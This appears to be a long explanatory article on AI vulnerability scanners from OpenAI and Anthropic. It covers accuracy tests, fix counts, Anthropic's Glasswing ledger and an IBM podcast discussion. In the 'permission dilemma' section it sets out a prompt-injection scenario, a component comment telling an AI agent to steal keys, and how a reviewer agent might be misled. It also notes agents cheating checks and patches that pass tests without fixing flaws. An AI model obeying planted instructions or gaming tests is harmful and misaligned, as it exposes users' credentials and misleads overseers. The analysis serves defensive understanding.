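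Codex found about 55 real flaws in that test, while the Endor Labs product found 192, or 43.5 per cent of those on its list. If both tools were tested against the same list, Codex found only about 12 per cent of the flaws on it. Johnson and Durieux attribute this mainly to code that was never read. In one large Java codebase, Codex and Claude each examined less than a tenth of the code that mattered for security.

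In DeepSource's *Benchmarks*, ordinary Codex does much better overall on a public set of known vulnerabilities. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high, was 77.7 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for DeepSource's own product. Snyk, Endor Labs and DeepSource all sell security tools, and each ranks its own product first in its main results. Their rankings therefore deserve less trust than details that count against their own products, such as the seven flaws that Snyk Code missed.

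These tests suggest that ordinary Codex is usually right when it reports a flaw but can miss many others. Validation should make Codex Security at least as precise, but none of the tests measured its precision against a complete list of flaws.

### Scanning the same code again

Most of these tests ran each tool only once, so they could not show how much an agent's findings vary from scan to scan. An earlier Snyk study, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), measured this by having five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each. It also compared their reports with those of Snyk Code.

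Of the 158 model findings that Snyk Code had also reported, 134 appeared in all five scans. The models' other 161 findings were much less consistent, with 22 appearing in all five scans and 80 in just one.

Keeping only the findings that recur does not remove every false positive, because a model can make the same mistake every time. All 25 scans of one application reported an SQL injection in a function that looked as if it sent a command to a database. The function actually printed the command and returned an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. In another application, all 25 scans reported an injection in the code for deleting a to-do item. Snyk Code had missed it, and the researchers concluded that it was probably real.

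General agents seem less consistent on harder problems. *Antaeus* (2026) tested several, including Codex with GPT-5.4, on 35 logic vulnerabilities that depend on code in different parts of a repository. Over three repeated runs, each agent found the same confirmed flaw less than 60 per cent of the time on average. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that Codex gave inconsistent results over three runs with the same instructions and web plugin, and recommends repeating such tests.

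None of these studies repeated scans with Codex Security. Its validation step may remove some unstable findings, but it cannot find flaws the agent missed.

### Findings counted as fixed

OpenAI reported that Codex Security cloud had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases by 22 June. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically determined that over 500,000 were fixed. The average codebase had about 1,000 scanned commits, 2 findings that people marked as fixed, and 17 that the system judged to be fixed.

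The 70,000 findings marked as fixed are the best evidence in OpenAI's totals that customers found the agent useful, because somebody looked at each one and recorded a repair. But a developer may change harmless code to make a warning go away, or mark a finding as fixed to clear it from the list.

The larger number depends on an automatic check that OpenAI has not explained. If the system compares old and new code, it might count a flaw as fixed when a programmer deletes the whole feature. That would make the software safer, but not because of the agent. If the system instead scans the code again for the same finding, it could count a flaw as repaired when the new scan merely missed it. An agent that rediscovers a flaw 60 per cent of the time would wrongly count 40 per cent of the untouched flaws as fixed after a single new scan. False positives that fail to reappear would also count as repairs.

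A graphic in OpenAI's post shows "500K+ Fixed findings" without mentioning that the count is automatic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* mentions this but leaves out the 70,000 that people had marked.

OpenAI also did not say how many findings the agent had reported in total. If the two counts don't overlap, they add up to about 570,000, which would be 57 per cent of a million findings but less than 6 per cent of ten million. OpenAI did not say how many findings customers dismissed as false either, which would be the most useful addition for estimating the agent's precision.

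Later in the year, OpenAI still cited its June totals for commits and codebases as "previously reported results". The newer numbers on its Daybreak home page, such as 143 patches accepted by open-source projects, come from a separate programme in which security experts review the findings before maintainers see them.

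## Anthropic's rival product and the competition between the two

Anthropic introduced a competing product, Claude Code Security, on 20 February 2026, two weeks before OpenAI launched Codex Security. It is part of the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tool scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for people to review.

Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) made much the same argument against rule-based scanners that OpenAI made later, in March. Claude reads the code, works out how its parts interact and follows data through the application, rather than relying on fixed rules.

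Claude then rechecks each finding, trying to prove or disprove it before an analyst sees it. The findings that survive appear on a dashboard with ratings for severity and confidence. Anthropic added the confidence rating because it is often impossible to tell from source code alone whether a problem is real. In the case of the invoice server with the outdated comment, for example, a severe finding with low confidence would give a reviewer a reason to check how the company hosts the server.

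Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise and Team plans could apply for the limited research preview, and open-source maintainers could apply for free, faster access.

Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, some decades old. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) had described these as high-severity flaws that the model found in a sandbox with little or no prompting. Anthropic was still sorting and reporting them when it announced the product, so outsiders could not yet check most of them. OpenAI's launch list of vulnerabilities was far shorter, but every entry had a CVE number.

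### The two products at launch

| | Claude Code Security, 20 February | Codex Security, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Reads the code and follows data between components | Writes a threat model, which users can edit, and searches with it as a guide |
| Checking a finding | The model re-examines it and tries to prove or disprove it | The agent tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy, where possible |
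| Patches | Suggests a patch, which a person must approve | Suggests a patch, which a person must approve |
| Customers | Enterprise and Team, by application | Enterprise, Business and Edu, with Pro in some of OpenAI's statements |
| Open-source maintainers | Free, faster access by application | Free access through a separate programme |
| Price | Not in the announcement | First month free |

SiliconANGLE wrote that the two products worked "in a similar manner", which is fair except for how they check findings. Anthropic's announcement describes the model examining each finding a second time and does not mention running the customer's software. The difference matters for code like the function in Snyk's earlier test that only printed its database command. A model that rereads such code can repeat its mistake, whereas an attempted attack would fail. But rereading works even on software that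 is hard to start in a sandbox, such as the bank's payment system.

The best available comparisons favour Anthropic. Claude Code's security review beat Codex Security in Snyk's larger test, and Anthropic's example harness did better on real code changes. Neither result necessarily applies to the product Anthropic sells to companies. Snyk also has a commercial tie to Anthropic because it builds Claude into its own products, according to Help Net Security's *Snyk integrates Claude to advance AI-native application security*.

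### The fall in security shares

Investors reacted to Claude Code Security by selling cybersecurity shares on the day it was announced, a Friday. CrowdStrike fell by as much as 6.5 per cent and Cloudflare by more than 6 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'*. An exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies lost up to 3.8 per cent. Suresh (2026) reported in *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* that CrowdStrike fell further to close nearly 8 per cent lower, and that Okta closed more than 9 per cent lower.

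JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the components of their software, had the largest drop that day. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, put it at nearly 25 per cent. The following Monday, CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each lost around 11 per cent.

Most of these companies do not mainly sell code scanning. CrowdStrike monitors computers for intrusions and Okta manages employees' logins, and a tool that reads source code does not replace either service. Barclays called the sell-off "incongruent" and did not consider Anthropic's tool a competitor to any of the companies the bank covered. JFrog's business is closer to Anthropic's product, which may explain why its shares fell further.

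Investors may instead have been betting that AI companies would move into the rest of the security business later. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, a company that pays outside researchers to find bugs, disagreed. He said in SecureWorld's *Did AI Just Kill Cybersecurity?* that AI reduces the value of certain features but increases the total amount of security work, because attackers use AI too. By April, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares had also fallen, were Anthropic's partners.

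### One supplier for writing and checking code

Axios reported in March that many security executives expected customers to keep using several suppliers. Some of these executives presumably sell rival products, but there is also a technical reason to be wary of using one company's models on both sides.

A coding agent writing a new page for a staff directory might wrongly assume that every employee is allowed to see home addresses, and so leave out the permission check. If the same model later reviews the page, it may make the same assumption and report nothing. A rival's model could make it too, since AI companies train on much of the same public code, but the two models probably share fewer mistakes than two copies of one model.

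Nobody knows how large this effect is. The tests by Snyk and by Yang and colleagues mostly used real mistakes from established projects and flaws that models had planted deliberately. A proper test would collect the flaws a model introduces by accident while programming and compare how many each company's scanner finds.

The Axios article included no response from OpenAI or Anthropic to the executives' argument. The companies' descriptions of their own practice come closest to a reply. At Anthropic, Claude reviews code as it writes it, and the code then goes through a separate, mandatory review at the testing stage. This makes it harder for code from a careless session to pass based only on that session's own review. But a customer who used Claude for both steps would still depend on a single supplier.

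Both companies support a mix of tools. OpenAI advises developers to keep their existing scanners, and Anthropic supplies Claude to Snyk. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, said of the partnership that "detection was never the bottleneck" in AI security.

There is some precedent for customers buying both from one company. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* compared the launch with Amazon, Microsoft and Google's moves into security for their own cloud platforms, and many businesses now buy those services. The executives are probably right that large companies will use several suppliers, but a small team that already pays for a coding agent may well accept the scanner that comes with it.

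### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. The model was general-purpose, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked it above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through the project, Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

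Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic described three of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found:

- A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
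- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, was in a line that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, used together, let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine.

The FFmpeg case shows the same limit of fuzzing as the redirect example. A fuzzer can run a line any number of times without a crash if it never tries the one bad value. Each flaw in a chain like the Linux one may look minor alone, so a scanner that judges findings one at a time could rate the severity of all of them too low.

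Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies Just A Day After IPO*. This is stronger evidence than a count of findings from Anthropic, because Mozilla accepted the flaws and repaired them. In May, Anthropic said that a release from Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose these examples, and a larger number of patches does not show how serious the flaws were.

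Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, rejected the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had patches. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that, of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the security company Aisle had found six and Mythos Preview one. That is a small sample from one project, and Aisle and Anthropic may have put very different amounts of effort into the search.

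### Restricted and broader release

Anthropic restricted Mythos because the skills that help a defender find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted the owners of important software to fix flaws first. It also said it needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs before it could release such models widely.

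OpenAI offered Codex Security more broadly. It opened the product to organisations on ordinary ChatGPT plans in March and made it part of Daybreak in May. Ian Brelinsky, who works on the product, told Axios that the company wanted to be sure it was "empowering defenders". A good argument for broad access is that most vulnerable software belongs to organisations that would never be chosen as partners, and their attackers do not need the best model available.

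Codex Security and Mythos were different kinds of release, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. A scanner that works on a customer's connected repository is harder to misuse than direct access to a model that can write attacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) noted in June that OpenAI also vetted researchers and organisations for access to such models. Anthropic sold its scanner much more widely than Mythos. In the spring it renamed the scanner Claude Security and opened a public beta to all Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* said that hundreds of organisations had tried the preview and that the new version could run scheduled scans. The beta used Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. A Claude Security plugin followed in July.

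Anthropic also loosened its policy on the stronger models. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would soon offer models that capable to all customers. But days later, while expanding Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

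The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic's next releases suggest a compromise. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that diverted many security requests, including some legitimate ones, and reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for organisations it had approved. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted the controls.

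In August, Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it divided its vetting scheme into three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Customers on any paid plan, including plans for individuals, can join the scheme if they apply and qualify, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

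By December, the two companies had adopted similar arrangements. Each sells a scanner to ordinary business customers, puts filters on its public models, and vets the people who want fewer restrictions. Anthropic's strongest security model is Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's specialised security model is GPT-6 Cyber. Google competes with both companies. Its Big Sleep agent searches for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes patches.

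### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic has published far more detail than OpenAI about what happens to its findings in open-source software. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
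| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A ledger below the totals has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. While a flaw is secret, its entry shows a hash, a short code that anyone with the full description can compute but nobody can turn back into the description. When Anthropic publishes the description, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the text. This partly answers Schneier's complaint about secrecy, but it does not prove that a flaw is real, because a mistaken description also produces a valid hash.

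VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and found only 217 entries marked as fixed. That was 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had since added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers and not marked as fixed.

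Some of this criticism depends on which count of fixes is used. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's article with the dashboard and noted that maintainers had patched 629 findings, of which the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic may be leaving patched flaws in another category until it is ready to publish their details. VulnCheck's own researcher had used the higher count two months earlier. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, gives 421 patched findings in September, so by that count maintainers had patched 208 more since then, rather than 15.

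The repair rate also depends on the denominator. The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all candidates, but maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 629 patches are 12 per cent of the findings that Anthropic has reported. At least 2,770 of the 4,866 open reports were added after the September count, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. Twelve per cent is still low, but it is double the share in May, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent. The number of reported but unrepaired flaws has roughly tripled since then.

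Duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck was also wrong to take the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed. The worry about delay still has some basis, since Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so some maintainers received the same bug more than once.

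VulnCheck's criticism of the 94.2 per cent "true positive rate" is stronger. The figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total, and Anthropic prioritises the ones that seem most serious. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

Severity ratings are another weak point. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. OpenAI had also described exaggerated severity in its own beta.

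The reports that skip human review appear much less reliable. On 8 October, Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explained that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

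Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. VulnCheck attributes them to OSS Scanner. Of the first 34, Stenberg rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine still to assess. Precision on this batch would be between 18 and 44 per cent, depending on how many of those nine are real. Curl has been examined unusually closely, so other projects may see better results.

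VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited two of them, and concluded that the danger had been overstated. But Project Glasswing succeeds when defenders repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, so a low number of attacks is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless. The count also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software.

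Anthropic had not replied to questions about VulnCheck's criticism when Poireault's article appeared on 11 November. On its dashboard, last updated a week before VulnCheck published, Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the true positive rate, but says it lags because patches take a long time. Without a total number of findings from OpenAI, nobody can work out the same rates for Codex Security.

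Cornelißen, whose company runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, says the company checks every finding before reporting it and attaches evidence that maintainers can reproduce. The company says projects have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. The figure covers only 15 projects, but it suggests that maintainers act on well-supported reports when the number is manageable.

Better patches could also save maintainers time, but neither company's models reliably produce them for hard flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password used vetted access to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and asked both models to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions, the feedback from tests and the accuracy of the information they supplied. A patch succeeded only if it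 closed every known way to exploit the flaw and broke nothing else, and both models had a low success rate. Some patches closed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause.

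## The discussion on IBM's Mixture of Experts podcast

*AI code security*, the 13 March 2026 episode of IBM's podcast Mixture of Experts, opened with just under twelve minutes on Codex Security. The host, Tim Hwang, spoke with Sandi Besen, an AI engineer; Ambhi Ganesan, who leads AI transformation work for the Americas; and Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a principal research scientist. IBM notes that the participants speak for themselves, not for the company.

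The product was a week old when the panel discussed it, and nobody on the panel described using it. They were reasoning from OpenAI's announcement, and later evidence is relevant to most of what they said.

### Is Codex Security just Codex?

Hwang asked why OpenAI needed a separate product when a user could ask Codex to look for vulnerabilities. Besen agreed that a general agent could technically do the work, but thought Codex Security differed in its harness, which had prompts, context, memory and tools for one narrow job. Besen guessed that ordinary Codex would probably do worse on OpenAI's benchmarks, but added "who knows".

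By contrast, in the direct comparison by Yang and colleagues, ordinary Codex found more flaws than Codex Security when both used the same model, although the test kept the agent from running much code.

One reason may be that strong models need less help. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* using DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. DeepSec selects suspicious files with simple rules, then has an agent investigate them and recheck its findings. The researchers scanned a real product whose flaws nobody had published, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

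In one condition, the agent got only a short request to look for vulnerabilities in a file. In the other, it got detailed instructions on types of vulnerability and false positives, plus a CodeQL-generated map of how the functions connect and where data flows. The researchers gave each finding 2 to 5 points based on severity and averaged the results of two runs.

| Model | Kind of model | Gain in points from the richer harness |
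|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Small, open-weight | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | Mid-tier, open-weight | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 | Strong, low-cost | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Among the most capable | 2% |

The 2 per cent gain is within the normal variation between runs. GPT-5.5 made fewer false reports with the richer harness, so the extra material may save reviewers time. Both conditions kept DeepSec's selection and rechecking steps, so the figures measure the value of the instructions and context, not of the whole harness.

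Tests of general programming also give the model most of the credit. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. "Scaffold" is another word for harness. Bulut split each agent's ability into three parts:

ability = model effect + harness effect + pair effect

The pair effect covers how well a particular model and harness work together, along with chance differences between runs. The chance p of solving a task then depends on how far the agent's ability exceeds the task's difficulty:

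log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Across all 166 runs, models accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in ability and harnesses for 38 per cent. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so nobody can tell whether those models did well because of the harness. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped enough to separate them, the shares were 81 per cent for the model, 14 for the harness and 5 for the particular pairing of the two. With so few runs, the harness share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 per cent.

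These shares depend on which agents are in the sample. The SWE-bench runs go back to October 2023, and the weak early models among them make differences between models look large. For a customer choosing between two current models, the harness might matter relatively more.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) partly avoids this problem by running three recent open-weight models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks. The task explained 32 per cent of the variation in individual results, the model 2.7 per cent and the harness 0.3 per cent. The harness had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

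Some models are more sensitive to the harness than others. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 per cent, with an agent from the IT company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26 per cent with the same agent, but 38 to 39 per cent in two other harnesses. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gained or lost 4 to 10 points depending on the harness, a difference that can easily change which product ranks first.

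Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, gives the harness far more credit. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in one month after pointing AI agents at its code, and Grinstead credits the model and the harness about equally, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it does not necessarily conflict with Bulut's figures. The 8 or 14 per cent describes differences among harnesses that all let the model work on a repository in some way, and a model with no harness could not have fixed anything.

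### Who can validate a finding

Besen made a better argument later in the segment. Bots already post suspected bugs on large public projects, often only because some code resembles a known mistake. Besen thought a finding was worth much more if the agent had confirmed the flaw by running the software in a sandbox, and that only a company that controlled the whole process could offer this.

Mozilla's experience supports the first half of that argument. In its harness, a model ranks the files before an agent works on them. The agent then gets a narrow problem with a clear test for success and keeps trying. A second agent removes false positives by checking the result and catching cases where the first one cheated.

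But Mozilla built this itself. Galea Curmi and Wilde also added a step to an open-source scanner to confirm flaws with working demonstrations. Grinstead explains how to build a basic version by giving ordinary Codex or Claude Code a single prompt. A company can therefore validate findings without OpenAI's product if its engineers have time. Mozilla also had years of investment in fuzzing and automated testing, and a team without those would gain more from a ready-made service.

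Validation also comes only after discovery. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents from finding a flaw to repairing it, identifies discovery as the main bottleneck. Using several models may help discovery more than refining one harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 separate flaws across all their scans, but no single combination of model and harness found more than 60.4 per cent of them in two runs. The command-line version of Codex Security can run other companies' models, so a customer could try several models with OpenAI's harness.

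### Products and diminishing returns

Ganesan saw the launch as product strategy, saying that gains from models alone were starting to diminish, "at least with the current crop", so AI companies would compete through products for particular business functions. Ganesan also argued that companies prefer a product that fits their existing work to a general agent they have to find a use for. Hwang compared this problem to the one faced by early personal computer makers, who struggled to explain what the machines were for and suggested storing recipes.

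The claim about diminishing gains has not held up well, at least for security work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than a month after the claim. In tests by Yang and colleagues, using a newer model improved results more than using a specialised harness did.

The forecast of more products was right anyway. OpenAI has since turned Codex Security into a family of products, including a kit for building scans into other software. They are all for security, so they don't show whether Ganesan was right to expect OpenAI to do the same for other business functions.

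Fast progress in models does not weaken Ganesan's point about convenience and may strengthen it, because a supplier can replace the model without making customers rebuild anything. Fast progress also pressures the supplier to replace it quickly, since a specialised product with an old model can fall behind a general agent within months.

Hwang asked El Maghraoui how well such products would protect OpenAI from competitors. El Maghraoui expected general and specialised agents to develop side by side. Later evidence suggests that the protection is weak. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that some models matched the yield of the most capable ones at about a tenth of the cost, using a harness anyone can download.

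### The defender's advantage

El Maghraoui said people had feared AI for years as a tool for attackers. To El Maghraoui, Codex Security suggested "the birth of a defender's advantage", because an agent could scan code faster than any person and help fix flaws before anyone exploited them. El Maghraoui also asked whether it meant the end of false positives.

Judging by the precision figures for Codex Security and similar agents, false positives were still a problem. OpenAI evidently expects them to continue, since its command-line tool has a command for marking them. The user gives a reason, and later scans dismiss a matching finding only if that reason still applies.

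The defender's advantage is a more serious idea. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders have already repaired 80 of them. If an attacker finds a random 10 of the original 100, on average only 2 can still be exploited. The number would be lower if both sides used similar tools and tended to find the same flaws.

This protects only people who install the repairs. Everyone else is still exposed to all 10, and attackers can use the published repairs to find the others. A large number of discoveries could therefore make careful users safer while increasing the risk to those who are slow to update.

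The number of new CVEs has risen sharply. VulnCheck counted more than 48,000 in 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, although in the middle of the year forecasters expected only about 66,000 for the whole year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth partly to AI and partly to changes in how organisations report flaws.

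Attackers have exploited a shrinking share of these flaws, even as the number exploited has risen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs at 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* reports that the number of exploited flaws grew by 10 per cent from the previous six months, to 495, while the number of CVEs grew by 45 per cent. The ratio therefore fell by roughly a quarter from the previous six months (1.10 / 1.45 ≈ 0.76).

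Google's figures show a steeper rise. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google counted an average of 18 exploited vulnerabilities a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Attacks on zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, rose from 8 to 11 a month. VulnCheck's 495 is about 83 a month, so the two companies count differently, but both counts rose.

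Attackers also seem to be moving faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Part of this drop may come from the rise in newly published flaws, since exploited flaws tend to be newer when more flaws are new. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication hardly changed, at about 200 per half-year.

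Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same as the overall rate. AI-found flaws therefore don't appear unusually dangerous, though many are recent and exploitation often comes months or years after publication.

Garrity concludes that wider access to advanced models is more likely to help defenders than attackers. That may be right, but VulnCheck's exploitation data ends in June, before most of the CVEs appeared. VulnCheck's ratio implies about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of the year, which leaves some 65,000 for the following four and a half months. These figures also cannot show how many attacks would have happened if nobody had found and repaired the flaws.

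Hwang asked whether tools like Codex Security meant agents would do less harm to security than people feared. Ganesan replied that agents could create new risks and help defenders at the same time. His answer fits the evidence better than talk of a lasting advantage. Google has since reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first.

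### The permission dilemma

El Maghraoui also raised what she called a "permission dilemma". To work well, a tool like Codex Security needs permission to read, run and eventually change a company's code. An attacker who took over the agent would gain the same access, so a company might need a second agent to watch the first.

Garrity found that in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited flaws in security tools faster than flaws in most other kinds of software. The affected tools included Microsoft Defender and Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Garrity thinks attackers move faster on these tools probably because companies install them widely and give them extensive access.

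The danger depends on where a scan runs. In the cloud, the agent works in an isolated container. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the container can use the network while it installs the software the project needs. Codex removes any secrets the customer supplied for that step before the agent starts work, and the agent normally works offline. The agent also can't change the customer's repository by itself, which removes the most dangerous of the three powers. But the cloud service still holds a list of unrepaired flaws with evidence of how to trigger them, and a thief who got into a customer's account would want that list however secure the container is.

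Local scans have broader access. They run with the user's own permissions, according to Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation for the command-line package. By default, a scan can read any file on the computer that the user can read, but can write only to the scanned project and the scan's own storage. Programs it starts may also inherit unrelated passwords and access tokens. OpenAI advises users to remove unrelated credentials first and to scan only repositories they trust. The advice to scan only trusted repositories is awkward for a security tool, because people often most want to check code they don't trust.

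Suppose a developer scans the staff directory on a laptop that also stores a key to the company's servers. One of the directory's third-party components contains a comment with instructions for any AI agent to find such keys and send them to an outside address. If the agent follows these instructions, the scan's permissions let it read the key. Sending the key requires network access, which Codex normally blocks, so the agent has to ask for permission.

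In ordinary Codex, that request goes to the user by default, but in a local security scan it goes to a reviewer agent much like the one El Maghraoui proposed. The reviewer looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy things. It refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

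This should stop the theft in the example. However, the reviewer examines only requests that go beyond the agent's existing permissions, so it would not review the agent's first step, reading the key. The reviewer is also a language model, so a well-written comment might mislead it too. Users who want a firmer limit can have the scan refuse every request that exceeds the agent's permissions, although the agent may then be unable to test some flaws.

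Besen said that outsiders could not see how AI companies govern these agents, and hoped the companies would share more. OpenAI now publishes the reviewer's default rules, and business customers can replace part of them. OpenAI also says that when its staff use Codex, it limits web searches to stored copies of pages, blocks a popular text-sharing site and keeps login details in the operating system's protected storage.

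A reviewer agent protects against code that misleads the scanner, but not against an attacker who breaks into the supplier. Hwang said that customers would be putting a lot of trust in OpenAI, and Besen replied that they already trusted all their providers in this way.

Later in the episode, Ganesan suggested dividing the work between agents so that none can both access data and take actions. A scanner can't follow this rule completely, because it has to run the code it reads. A company can still get some of the benefit by running local scans in a container that holds only one repository and the credentials the scan needs.

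## The public command-line tool and the limits on who may use it

On 28 July 2026, OpenAI published the Codex Security command-line tool for local scans, along with a TypeScript library for building scans into other software. Both are open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code.

Readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, noticed the release before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI then wrote that "Hacker News found it before we had a chance to share it here". This message probably came about a day after the release, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, already linked to it on 29 July. The blog post *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* gives the gap as five days.

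### What OpenAI opened and what it kept

The package includes the program, its data formats and a copy of the Codex Security plugin, with the instructions that guide a scan, according to Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI*. The command-line tool therefore uses the same method as the plugin. It adds features a team needs to scan many projects over time, such as a scan history, cost limits and a way to record false positives.

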